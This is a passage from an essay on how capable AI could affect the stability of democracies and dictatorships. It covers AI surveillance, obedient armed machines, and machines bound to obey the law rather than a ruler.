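Rulers sometimes give up power. Bhutan's kings introduced parliamentary elections in 2008, although many of their subjects were reluctant, and V-Dem still classes the country as a democracy, if a borderline one. But a secure dictatorship becomes a democracy only if the dictator agrees, while one ambitious person can begin to capture a democracy even if nobody else wants it. Change for the better has often depended on rulers' mistakes or on pressure they could not resist, and capable AI would reduce both.

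Even if dictatorships are not attractors, one of them might last forever. If a world keeps alternating between democracy and short-lived dictatorship, each new dictator has another chance to stay in power long enough to make his rule permanent. Suppose each has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding. After 35 dictatorships, the chance that at least one has succeeded is about 51 per cent (1 − 0.98³⁵). Democracies could entrench protections against this, but they would have to do so before a dictator succeeded.

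Armstrong recalls that surveillance had so far changed very little, bringing neither the repression critics feared nor the fall in crime supporters promised. His main example is Britain, which installed huge numbers of cameras and remained politically acceptable. V-Dem now lists Britain as autocratizing, largely because freedom of expression and the media have declined, but this does not show that the cameras caused the decline. More importantly, Armstrong's evidence comes from surveillance that relied on people to watch the footage. AI systems could watch every camera at once, and armed machines could act on what those systems saw.

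Such systems would hold some forms in place better than others. They could catch rebels and plotting generals, but they would not stop a leader who abused his lawful authority, because he would be giving them their orders. In the two-state model, machines that obey whoever is in charge make cruelty harder to recover from but not much harder to fall into. They therefore shift the balance towards dictatorship, even if they also prevent some coups.

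Machines that obeyed the law instead of a person could make a democracy less likely to turn into a dictatorship, because they would refuse to help a president cancel an election. They would also enforce whatever the law said about digital minds, and would stop anyone who broke into a data centre to free those minds.
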